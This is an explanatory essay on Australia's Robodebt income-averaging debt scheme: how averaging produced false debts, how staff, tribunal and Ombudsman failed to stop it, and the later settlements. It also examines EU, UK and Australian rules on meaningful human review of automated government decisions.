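Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink. Employers report to the tax office, but only as a total for a period that can be the whole financial year. For years DHS compared the two sets of figures and picked out about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to provide detailed pay information, and only then might DHS raise a debt. Officers averaged a person's earnings "relatively seldom", usually with the recipient's agreement and other supporting information, according to the Royal Commission's report, quoted in the legal magazine LSJ.

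In its 2015 budget, the government adopted a plan to review 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years. At the old pace this would have taken 43 years. Ministers expected the package that included the plan to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years. DHS could achieve those savings only if its staff did little work on most cases. The estimate was also optimistic because officers had already reviewed the most suspicious files from those years and had probably found most of the recoverable money.

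The scheme went through four main versions, which Services Australia, the agency that succeeded DHS, lists for its staff in *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In the first, the manual process of 2015, officers still handled the cases. But if a recipient did not reply, officers relied on the tax office's figure instead of asking the employer for details.

The second version, Online Compliance Intervention, started on a small scale in July 2016 and was fully running in September. Software now compared the figures, prompted the recipient to explain the difference online and calculated the debt. DHS told compliance officers to direct anyone who contacted them to the website. DHS was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers used to review in a year.

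The website sometimes crashed or deleted income people had already declared, and the program counted some earnings twice because it treated two versions of an employer's name as different firms. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), DHS paused the online system in January 2017 to improve it. Two more versions followed, Employment Income Confirmation and Check and Update Past Income. DHS had to bring in many temporary and agency workers to deal with enquiries, so staff became more involved again. The department still raised debts from averaged income until November 2019.

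### How averaging turned a truthful report into a debt

In an invented example, Megan earns 2,000 dollars in each of the first 13 fortnights of the financial year. She then loses her job, claims a benefit for the other 13 and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer gives the tax office the correct total but enters the whole year as the period of employment. The program divides the total by 26:

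13 × $2,000 = $26,000

$26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Megan's actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings she reported while on benefit | Not on benefit | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Megan now appears to have hidden 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year. Suppose, to keep the rule simple, that the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200. The alleged overpayment is then

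0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $400 a fortnight

13 × $400 = $5,200

DHS could add a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the bill to 5,720 dollars, although Megan owes nothing. Averaging understates her income for the months she worked, but this does not help her because she was not claiming a benefit then.

Michigan's unemployment agency made the same mistake with quarterly wages, but Robodebt could spread earnings over a whole year. In both cases the employer's total was correct. Robodebt would have reached the right answer if Megan's employer had entered the dates she worked, or if she had earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. The Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, later concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had declared.

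Many people on benefits do not have a steady income. In The Conversation, an expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission explains that averaging is especially unsuitable for people without standard full-time hours, including students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. In the report, the expert found averaging inconsistent with the social security policies that Australian governments had developed since the 1980s.

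DHS still calculated entitlement from fortnightly income, so ministers were partly right to insist that the system had not changed. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) points out that different information was going into the same calculation. DHS had replaced earnings checked by an officer with amounts that people might never have earned.

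### Proving a debt wrong

When Megan got the letter, she could go online to explain the difference. If she truthfully confirmed that she had earned 26,000 dollars that year, the program would use her answer to raise a debt against her, and nobody warned her of this. If she ignored the letter, the program would average her earnings anyway. To avoid the debt, she had to show what she had earned in each fortnight, in some cases as much as five years earlier, but DHS's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months.

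DHS, unlike Megan, had the legal power to demand pay records from her employer. Recipients could find these records hard to get because some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some recipients were reluctant to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. Yet the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter of a 2017 Senate report, states that the checking process had "largely been outsourced" to recipients.

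Many people never started to contest the output. The department sent letters to the addresses it had on file, although former recipients might have moved or stopped checking their online government account years before. The designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, much as the Dutch fines agency had once left its number off penalty notices. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact.

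The pilot should have been a warning. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the Royal Commission's conclusion that if the full scheme went like the pilot, 60 percent of the 866,857 planned reviews, or about 520,000, would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. The early results were worse. By 27 January 2017, DHS had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

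Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. DHS could recover money from current benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. It generated most of its orders to banks and the tax office automatically. The debt notice did not explain the calculation, so Megan might not have known that averaging was the problem.

Some recipients really had been overpaid. Reporting irregular earnings every fortnight is difficult, and people made mistakes. The later court settlement has a category for people whose debts, once DHS had recalculated them without averaging, were at least as large as the amount it had recovered. But DHS could not use averaging to distinguish those people from Megan, and even the people who did owe money could not find out how much or why.

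### What staff could see and stop

Luke Baker worked from 2014 to 2017 as an authorised review officer, an official who re-examines disputed decisions. He told the Royal Commission that the debt team used to explain each debt, but that these explanations were missing under Robodebt. InDaily (2023) reports his evidence that there was "no rationale" for the debts and that staff had no training in reviewing averaged debts. Internal review risked becoming nominal because reviewers had to judge calculations without seeing the reasons for them.

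In January 2017 a long-serving Centrelink worker gave a journalist a more detailed account, describing double-counted income, earnings that should not have counted, miscalculated benefit payments and unjustified penalties. Staff also had instructions that made it hard to correct errors. They were not allowed to check the program's results against evidence that the recipient or employer had already provided. If Megan had sent Centrelink her final payslip when she first claimed, an officer could have had the proof on file and been unable to use it.

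The extracts in Self Employed Australia also record the government's response. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, dictated comments for the journalist less than 15 minutes after hearing of the allegations. None of his comments addressed incorrect debts. A media statement dismissed the claims as incorrect. DHS then introduced a manual check, which the Royal Commission regarded as tacit confirmation that some of the concerns were valid.

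Other staff raised concerns inside the department. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers", as quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. Taylor and other public servants told the Royal Commission that the department had not taken their concerns seriously, The Canberra Times reports. Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, is suing the government, alleging mistreatment for raising concerns and taking part in the Royal Commission, according to *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026). No court has yet tested those allegations.

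Johnson (2023) describes anonymous submissions in which frontline workers told the Royal Commission that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. The workers wrote these after the government had conceded the point, so hindsight may have affected their memories. The complaints from early 2017 are better evidence, because staff made them while ministers were still defending the scheme.

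Workers at DHS had few answers to adjust, because the tax office supplied the income figure and the software averaged it. By contrast, the Polish caseworkers could change a profile if they gave a reason, and the American ones adjusted a child's scores. The DHS workers could see that debts were wrong and tell a manager, but the department measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. During 2016 it reported that success to the minister without mentioning the staff's concerns.

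### Why winning at the tribunal did not change the rule

A recipient could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of DHS and could set the debt aside. From 2016, several tribunal members set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove what a person had earned. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on the tribunal for decades, ruled explicitly that the method was unlawful. The former minister Bill Shorten counts this as the first of five such decisions by Carney. The Goulburn Post reports that Carney also held that recipients did not have to produce payslips to avoid a debt.

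DHS applied each of these rulings only to the person who had appealed. It obtained other evidence about that person, recalculated the debt, and went on averaging everyone else's income. Suppose that 1,000 people have wrong debts, and 20 of them go to the tribunal and win. The success rate on appeal is 100 percent, but 980 wrong debts remain. The proportion who appealed against Robodebt was probably not high, because an appeal took confidence and some understanding of a calculation that DHS had not explained.

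The tribunal could not order DHS to stop using the method on other people. But the law required the government to apply its policies with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, and the two departments had agreed to consider appealing when a significant legal question needed an answer. An appeal could have settled whether averaging was lawful, but by not appealing, DHS avoided the risk of a higher-level ruling against it. The Goulburn Post quotes an email in which an official worried that leaving a "zero-debt" ruling unchallenged would "open up Pandora's box". Carney testified that DHS had usually been quick to appeal.

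Tribunal members disagreed about averaging. The Canberra Times reports that 114 other decisions accepted it in the circumstances of the case, but the Royal Commission found that those decisions, unlike Carney's, did not consider the legal provisions that might make averaging unlawful. An official who wanted to believe in the method could still have found support in those decisions, which makes the failure to seek a definitive ruling harder to excuse.

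Few people could follow the disagreement, because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. Even the official who ran DHS's internal reviews had never read the key ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). So reviewers of new complaints could keep upholding debts that the tribunal would have cancelled.

One case did reach the policy department. In mid-2018 DHS sent it a ruling that relied on an article by Carney, and the department asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August the firm delivered draft advice that averaging was not permissible. Nobody acted on the draft or had it finalised, and the scheme ran for another 15 months.

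The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was better placed to examine the rule itself, and began an inquiry in January 2017. But officials at the Department of Social Services misled the investigators about legal advice from 2014, in which the department's own lawyers had doubted that averaging complied with the law. The officials eventually handed over the advice, but falsely claimed that the Department of Human Services had since changed its plan to meet the lawyers' concerns. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, the Ombudsman's April 2017 report, did not raise the question of legality and found that the program's rules accurately reflected the law.

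The Ombudsman made eight recommendations on the system's usability, transparency and fairness, and DHS accepted them all. In a follow-up, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) welcomed the "significant progress". The system may well have become easier to use, but DHS was still averaging income. It had also persuaded the Ombudsman's office to leave legality out of the follow-up. Ministers cited the 2017 report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

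Litigation finally changed the rule, though the first case nearly left it in place, as the tribunal rulings had. In 2019 a recipient named Masterton asked the Federal Court to review a debt calculated by averaging. Government lawyers advised DHS that averaging had no legal basis in that case. DHS could defend the method and get a ruling, or recalculate the debt to zero and hope the case would end. It chose to recalculate, correcting one debt to avoid a judgment about all the others. It also asked for the Solicitor-General's opinion, which arrived in September and went against averaging.

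A second case, Amato, ended in a settlement that included a court declaration that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a judge who later observed that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing against them.

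### Refunds, settlements and findings against officials

Recipients started a class action on the day of that announcement. In May 2020 the government agreed to cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging and to refund what people had paid. It could identify these debts from its own records, so people no longer had to prove anything individually. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court puts the debts at at least 1.763 billion dollars, of which the government had recovered about 751 million from some 381,000 people.

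The first settlement, in 2021, added about 112 million dollars. Documents from the Royal Commission then led to claims that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was, and in June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to 548.5 million. It covers some relatives and partners of people whose deaths a debt contributed to. Recipients who paid money can choose a fixed 1,750 dollars without evidence, while those who paid nothing can get 1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. One recipient objected that people again had to prove something about a time when they were least able to keep records, but the judge considered the requirement proportionate.

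The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government above 2.4 billion dollars. That is about the sum of the two settlements and the cancelled or refunded debts, so much of it seems to be money the government was never entitled to. Before the second settlement, the Royal Commission calculated a net cost of 565 million dollars, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*. Neither figure measures the distress of recipients, and the Royal Commission knew of a number who had died by suicide.

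The decision to use averaging came from senior officials and ministers more than from programmers. In February 2015 DHS told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, that the plan would need a change in the law. Within weeks, the proposal to Cabinet said no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Like the Polish MPs who never saw the target shares, Australia's Cabinet approved a system without knowing how it would work.

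The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated Morrison and five officials and found that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the policy department while it was preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared Morrison and the other three officials of corrupt conduct, and did not refer anyone for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence. The public service's own inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times (Wong, 2024, *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music*).

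### Whether a human in the loop would have prevented it

Many readers of the Royal Commission's report concluded that the scheme lacked human involvement. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who summed up the report's key message as "There should have been a human in the loop." The report gives this reading some support. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission called the system "extremely rigid" because the program could not go beyond its coded rules, and thought a trustworthy system needed "human agency at its centre".

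But the legal objection was to averaging itself, whether a person or a program did it. The lawyers who doubted it in 2014 were concerned with how the law calculated income, and the declaration in Amato was about what evidence could satisfy a decision maker. An official who signed Megan's debt notice after looking at the averaged figure would have had no more evidence than the program used. In the manual process of 2015, officers handled the cases and still relied on the tax data if nobody replied.

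Automation determined how many people the method harmed. At 20,000 reviews a year, DHS would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people. A slower scheme would have been just as unlawful, but the tribunal would have ruled before most of the damage was done.

The officers who reviewed files before 2015 protected people like Megan because they had the time and authority to ask her employer when she had worked. A reviewer without that authority could have done little more than sign the file. Software could also have used the mismatches lawfully, by requesting pay records from the employer or by passing the file to an officer when a recipient did not reply. Either would have shown that Megan owed nothing, but the first would have required employers to answer hundreds of thousands of requests, and the second would have required DHS to pay the staff it was trying to do without.

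## What the law requires of human review

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has restricted decisions "based solely on automated processing" that change someone's legal position or affect them in a similarly serious way. The restriction does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, so an agency has a reason to get an official to sign what the software produces, even if the official adds nothing. Regulators and courts have put much effort into distinguishing real participation from a mere signature.

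### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR permits a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*. Tax and benefit agencies will usually need legal permission, since people don't have contracts with the tax office. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention after decisions based on a contract or consent, but when a decision is based on a law, the legislature must put suitable safeguards in that law. A parent who receives a wrong automated decision about child benefit therefore depends mainly on national rules for the chance to put the case to an official.

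European regulators' joint guidelines state that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes both passages. The guidelines require reviewers to consider all the data relevant to the decision. The Dutch authority adds that if reviewers have no room to judge which facts matter, the decision may still count as solely automated. Review by an officer who could not use a payslip already on file, as happened at Centrelink, would probably fail this test.

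In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks and other businesses. Someone whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA to explain the score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank took the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan if the score was too low. Had the Court of Justice accepted SCHUFA's argument, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to applicants, and the bank could not have done so.

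The judgment concerned private contracts, so how far it applies to government casework is debatable. But its reasoning seems to fit an agency whose staff nearly always adopt the software's result, as the Polish caseworkers did. The Court's test is how much the outcome depends on the score. A very low override rate is relevant evidence of that dependence, especially if staff disagreed with the software but left the result unchanged.

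The ruling is harder to apply to software that only picks files for review. Officials who handled the Dutch childcare benefit cases were not supposed to know the score, so they could hardly have drawn on it. In October 2024 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised the government that risk selection of this kind is lawful without a specific statute if the agency has examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination in advance, repeats that assessment periodically, and has an official meaningfully review each selected case. A government answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2025) adds the condition that any consequences for the person may come only after the manual review. The childcare model would have had trouble meeting this condition, because selection alone could delay a new applicant's first payment.

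### The AI Act's oversight duties, and when they apply

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates certain software whether or not a person makes the final decision. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or examine asylum applications. Tax assessment is not listed as high-risk. The Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so a formula like Robodebt's might fall outside the Act even though the GDPR would cover it. The boundary is unclear because a 2026 amendment lists expert systems among the types of AI.

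The central provision, as currently worded in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires the agency using the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

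Article 14 has a much more specific rule for software that identifies people remotely from biometric data such as a face. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The people most likely to face such a check at a border could therefore go without a second reviewer.

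As of December 2026, neither article is binding yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators explained that the technical standards and the national supervisory bodies were late.

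For systems that public authorities already have in use by then, the deadline is 2 August 2030, unless a significant change to the design brings the duties forward. For some systems, the postponement therefore delays the rules by more than the general 16 months. Under the old timetable, a ministry that introduced a system for scoring benefit claims in November 2026 would have had to comply from the first day. Now it can introduce the same system as late as November 2027 and, if it leaves the design unchanged, need not comply until August 2030.

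A related duty already applies, but in a weaker form. From February 2025, organisations had to ensure that staff working with AI knew enough about it. Under the new regulation, they only have to take measures to support that knowledge, not guarantee any particular level. Article 22 of the GDPR could also change. DLA Piper (2026) reported in mid-2026 that a separate EU proposal on data and privacy law was still going through the legislative process.

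### The British rules since February 2026

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is based solely on automated processing if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". This puts the regulators' objection to token reviewers into statute. The new rules cover decisions taken since 5 February 2026, while the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) leave earlier decisions under the old law.

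The Act also changed the default rule on automated decisions from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", as Erskine-Fox puts it in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. An organisation may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people if it tells them about the decision, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

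A brief human review can remove all four safeguards. Suppose software cuts Omar's benefit without any official involved. Omar is entitled to all four. In Beth's case, the same software recommends the same cut, and an official spends three minutes on the file before agreeing. If those three minutes count as meaningful involvement, Beth is entitled to none of the safeguards, even though the software may have determined the outcome just as much. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) draws attention to this gap.

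Beth could still seek reconsideration or appeal in the ordinary way. Huq also cites the *Tameside* duty in English public law, which requires decision makers to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need, however much a computer was involved. An official who refused asylum after reading only a summary of the interview might have to explain why that was enough, but the applicant would first have to find out that a summary existed.

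The requirement depends largely on what "meaningful" means, which the Act does little to define. Anyone assessing whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that a given kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to determine whether a quick sign-off counts.

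The Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. It treats their decisions as automated only if the process contains no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Under that wording, nominal review would keep a decision from counting as automated, even if nobody ever used the opportunity to intervene.

The regulator has not settled the matter either. The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May, but in mid-November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice under regulations that came into force on 12 May. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026) expected the code before the end of the year.

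Organisations classify their own systems, and there are signs that they overstate human involvement. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the regulator found many employers describing their recruitment tools as decision support, when often no person was meaningfully involved. Although that finding concerns employers, benefit agencies have the same reason to prefer the decision-support label, and the Home Office's defence of IPIC also depends on it.

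### What a reviewer needs

The Dutch data protection authority has gone further than the legislators in describing what real review takes. It consulted on its guide in March 2025 and published the final version that July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, on the false assumptions that agencies make about reviewers. Neither document is law, but together they identify five things a reviewer needs.

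Reviewers first need information, especially facts that the program did not have. In one of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' examples, software treats an exceptionally high amount as a sign of fraud, while a person would see that someone had misplaced a comma. In another, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected. Reviewers also need to know roughly how the program works and how often it is wrong, or they would have to redo the whole assessment to judge its output. The order in which they see information also matters, because a reviewer who first reads the words "potential fraudster" will interpret everything else with that label in mind. The authority therefore suggests having staff make some decisions before they see the software's answer, as the child protection teams in Colorado did.

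Reviewers also need time. The authority sets no minimum, because a decision with smaller consequences may need less, but it warns against daily quotas. One of its tests of competence is whether the reviewer could make the decision without the algorithm. A reviewer who could not has no independent view to compare with the output. If a case demands more legal and technical knowledge than one person has, the authority recommends a team. It also cites an Austrian ruling that organisations must train and instruct reviewers not to adopt results uncritically.

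A written procedure is not enough to give human reviewers authority. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the English exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

Finally, reviewers must be able to disagree with the system without suffering for it. In Poland, a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". The Dutch authority does not want agencies to punish reviewers for mistakes, but accepts that incorrect decisions may have consequences. The fairest reading may be that an agency should treat a mistaken override no more harshly than a mistaken acceptance. Many agencies unintentionally treat overrides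 more harshly by asking reviewers for reasons only when they disagree with the system.

The AI Act covers this list unevenly. It expressly requires competence and authority. It also requires information about the system, but Article 14 does not give reviewers further facts about the person, which probably mattered most in the field studies. The Act does not mention time or protection from penalties, though "support" could include them.

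An agency could meet all five conditions on paper, so somebody has to check whether the reviewers catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily do this. The Dutch authority suggests inserting deliberately wrong outputs to see whether reviewers reject them.

Such a test can also supply the figure that an override rate lacks. In an invented example, software makes 5,000 recommendations in a month and staff override 200 of them, or 4 percent. The agency has also planted 100 wrong recommendations, and staff reject 30 of those. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, and every real override corrected an error, then the 200 overrides represent about 30 percent of the real errors:

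200 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 667 wrong recommendations

667 − 200 = 467 wrong decisions issued

So more than 9 percent of people would get a wrong decision, even though a person had reviewed every case. If some of the overrides were mistakes, the software would have made fewer errors than this. The method can measure whether staff notice departures from the rules, but not whether the rules are right. Centrelink staff could have caught every planted arithmetic error and still let every averaged debt through. The authority also notes that staff who know they are being observed may become less willing to question the algorithm.

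The EDPS also wants agencies whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to presume that the process is automated and treat the system as if it were running alone. It does not offer this as an interpretation of the law. If legislators adopted the presumption and attached the safeguards to it, Beth would have the same rights as Omar unless the agency could show that its reviewers made a difference, and agencies would gain nothing from a nominal reviewer.

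### Green's case against relying on oversight

All of these rules are based on the assumption that people can do the job under the right conditions, but Green thinks this assumption is mostly unfounded. Green surveyed 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents on two disputed kinds of American risk assessment. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Washington State allows some government use of facial recognition if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review".

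Policymakers seldom cited evidence that such review works. When they did cite research, they usually did so to express doubts, particularly about people relying too much on algorithms. Green concludes from the wider literature that people cannot reliably perform any of the functions these policies give them.

Green's second and more serious objection is that if human oversight does not work, requiring it makes things worse, because a government can adopt a flawed or controversial system and point to the human as the safeguard. Suppliers and agencies can also shift blame for harm onto the frontline employee who approved the output.

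The cases from welfare and immigration support parts of this. The Home Office answers criticism of both IPIC and its asylum summaries by pointing to the caseworker. But "cannot reliably perform" is too sweeping, because child protection workers in Allegheny County reduced racial bias by overriding the tool. The point about blame is also weaker, at least for the scandals that led to inquiries. The findings on Robodebt were mainly against ministers and senior officials. That may be because the scheme left so few frontline decisions to blame anyone for. If caseworkers had signed every debt notice, more of the blame might have fallen on them.

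Green would require an agency to go through two stages before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. First, the agency would justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate at all, and provide evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. If the system violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, adding a reviewer would not make it acceptable. Second, the agency would publish the justification, and could use the system only after democratic review and approval. Green does not want to ban algorithms from government, or to remove people and leave decisions to software.

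This might have stopped Robodebt, but only if the justification had mentioned averaging, which the proposal to Cabinet did not. Publication is the more valuable part of the second stage because Terry Carney or any welfare lawyer could have spotted the problem in a public document. The evidence requirement is weakened by the fact that agencies usually run the pilots. The Home Office tested its asylum summaries after removing the bad ones, and a similar trial could make almost any reviewer look effective.

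### What Binns defends, and the remaining disagreement

The best-known philosophical defence of human review is *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, a 2020 article by the computer scientist Reuben Binns. Binns starts from individual justice, the idea that an official should judge a case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases. An algorithm applies general patterns or rules, and however accurate it becomes, only a person can decide that a case is one its designers failed to imagine. The Dutch authority relies on Binns when it describes Article 22 as cooperation in which algorithms reflect general patterns and people attend to individual circumstances.

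Ada's case illustrates Binns's point. She forgot her interview on the day she was trying to keep her electricity on. A model might correctly calculate that most people who forget an interview have no good reason. Its prediction would not be a statistical error, so a reviewer looking for errors would approve it, but one who asked Ada what had happened that day would decide differently.

Green does not dispute this, and cites Binns for the point that individual justice requires human judgment where decisions involve ethics and context. Most of the experiments on oversight test whether people can improve on an algorithm's predictions, which is a different task from the one Binns describes, so poor results do not prove that people would fail at Binns's task. They are still a bad sign, because a reviewer who has neither the time nor the authority to correct a prediction will not have the time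 to hear Ada's story or the authority to act on it.

The main dispute is over whether an agency may start using a system before anyone knows whether its reviewers are effective. The European and British rules let it start once it has a reviewer or the required safeguards, and leave regulators to find out later whether the review was meaningful. Green would make the agency prove first that its reviewers are effective. That would delay some useful systems, and an agency cannot fully test reviewers in a process that does not exist yet. But waiting until afterwards for proof harms people like Megan, who would have had to repay a debt she did not owe while the government found out.

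Green's order seems right where the harm is serious and hard to reverse. It is less compelling for software that only awards benefits and sends every doubtful case to an official who can phone the claimant. For such software, the evidence on reviewers can come from use, if the agency collects it. Even then, Binns's argument implies that officials need to speak to the person if they are there to judge the individual case, so an agency that automates to avoid those conversations has removed the main reason for keeping the officials.

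## Controls on the system itself

An official who reviews individual cases cannot change the rule behind the decisions. In 2002 Bovens and Zouridis argued that building and linking an agency's systems is a form of legislation, so parliament should be able to check and adjust it. They also accepted that a large welfare state can no longer justify every decision individually. Most of their proposals therefore concern the system rather than individual cases.

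| Proposal | Who acts | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of how a new rule will become software | Parliament | Before the rule takes effect | See which policy choices the software involves, and change them |
| Continuing supervision | Parliament, the national audit office or a new authority | While the system is running | Examine particular agencies and report |
| Hardship clause | A citizen and an official | After an unjust result | Depart from the rule in that case |
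| Customer panel | People who use the service | While the system is running | Point out results that call for a change in the software |
| Public access to decision rules | Anyone | At any time | Check a decision, publicise a fault or go to court |

Bovens and Zouridis had not tested any of these ideas. Governments have since tried versions of several, and Australians have debated most of them since the Royal Commission into Robodebt reported in 2023.

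### Checks before a system goes into use

Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts government bills, now requires officials who want a bill to consider how computers will be used. Under its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), a system that makes administrative decisions under a law needs express authority in that law. If a bill needs to give such authority, officials must consult the Attorney-General's Department before drafting starts. This is a more limited version of the 2002 review, because it checks whether the law allows a computer to decide but not how the law will be interpreted in the software.

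It would also have missed Robodebt, because the proposal to Cabinet said that no legislation was needed, so nobody would have asked for a bill. Another reform addresses that gap by requiring every new policy proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, and whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed and agreed with any legal advice on that point, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). The Royal Commission also wanted the advice itself attached. The government preferred "clear, concise and succinct summaries", which lets the department seeking approval choose the wording.

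Neither check involves running the software. It can be hard to tell whether an agency has tested a system, as with Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has determined how much funding older people get for care at home, using answers that assessors enter from interviews. The health department says it ran 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the algorithm. But Aged Care Guide, an information service, reports that a Senate hearing revealed the algorithm was never trialled before it was introduced.

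Both accounts may be true. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the trials and consultations covered earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Under the new law, assessors also lost the power to change the result. Trials of the questions could not have shown what would happen to people whose assessors disagreed with the algorithm. If an agency had to prove beforehand that its system works, as Green proposes, the proof would have to cover the final version and the powers staff will have.

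### Audits of systems in use

An auditor comes later but can examine real decisions. The Ombudsman investigated another Australian system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, which cancels benefits when job seekers do not meet their obligations. In 2022 parliament gave officials more discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but the Ombudsman found that nobody had updated the software to include that step, as iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports. A reviewer of single cases was unlikely to find this fault. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025) puts the number of unlawful automatic cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024 at 964.

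Parliament had also required the employment department to establish a Digital Protections Framework as a safeguard for the system. More than three years after the 2022 law, the department had not done so, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. The Ombudsman learned of the potential problem with cancellations from the head of the department in December 2024, after the cancellations covered by the count had stopped. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted the recommendations addressed to it in the second of the Ombudsman's two reports.

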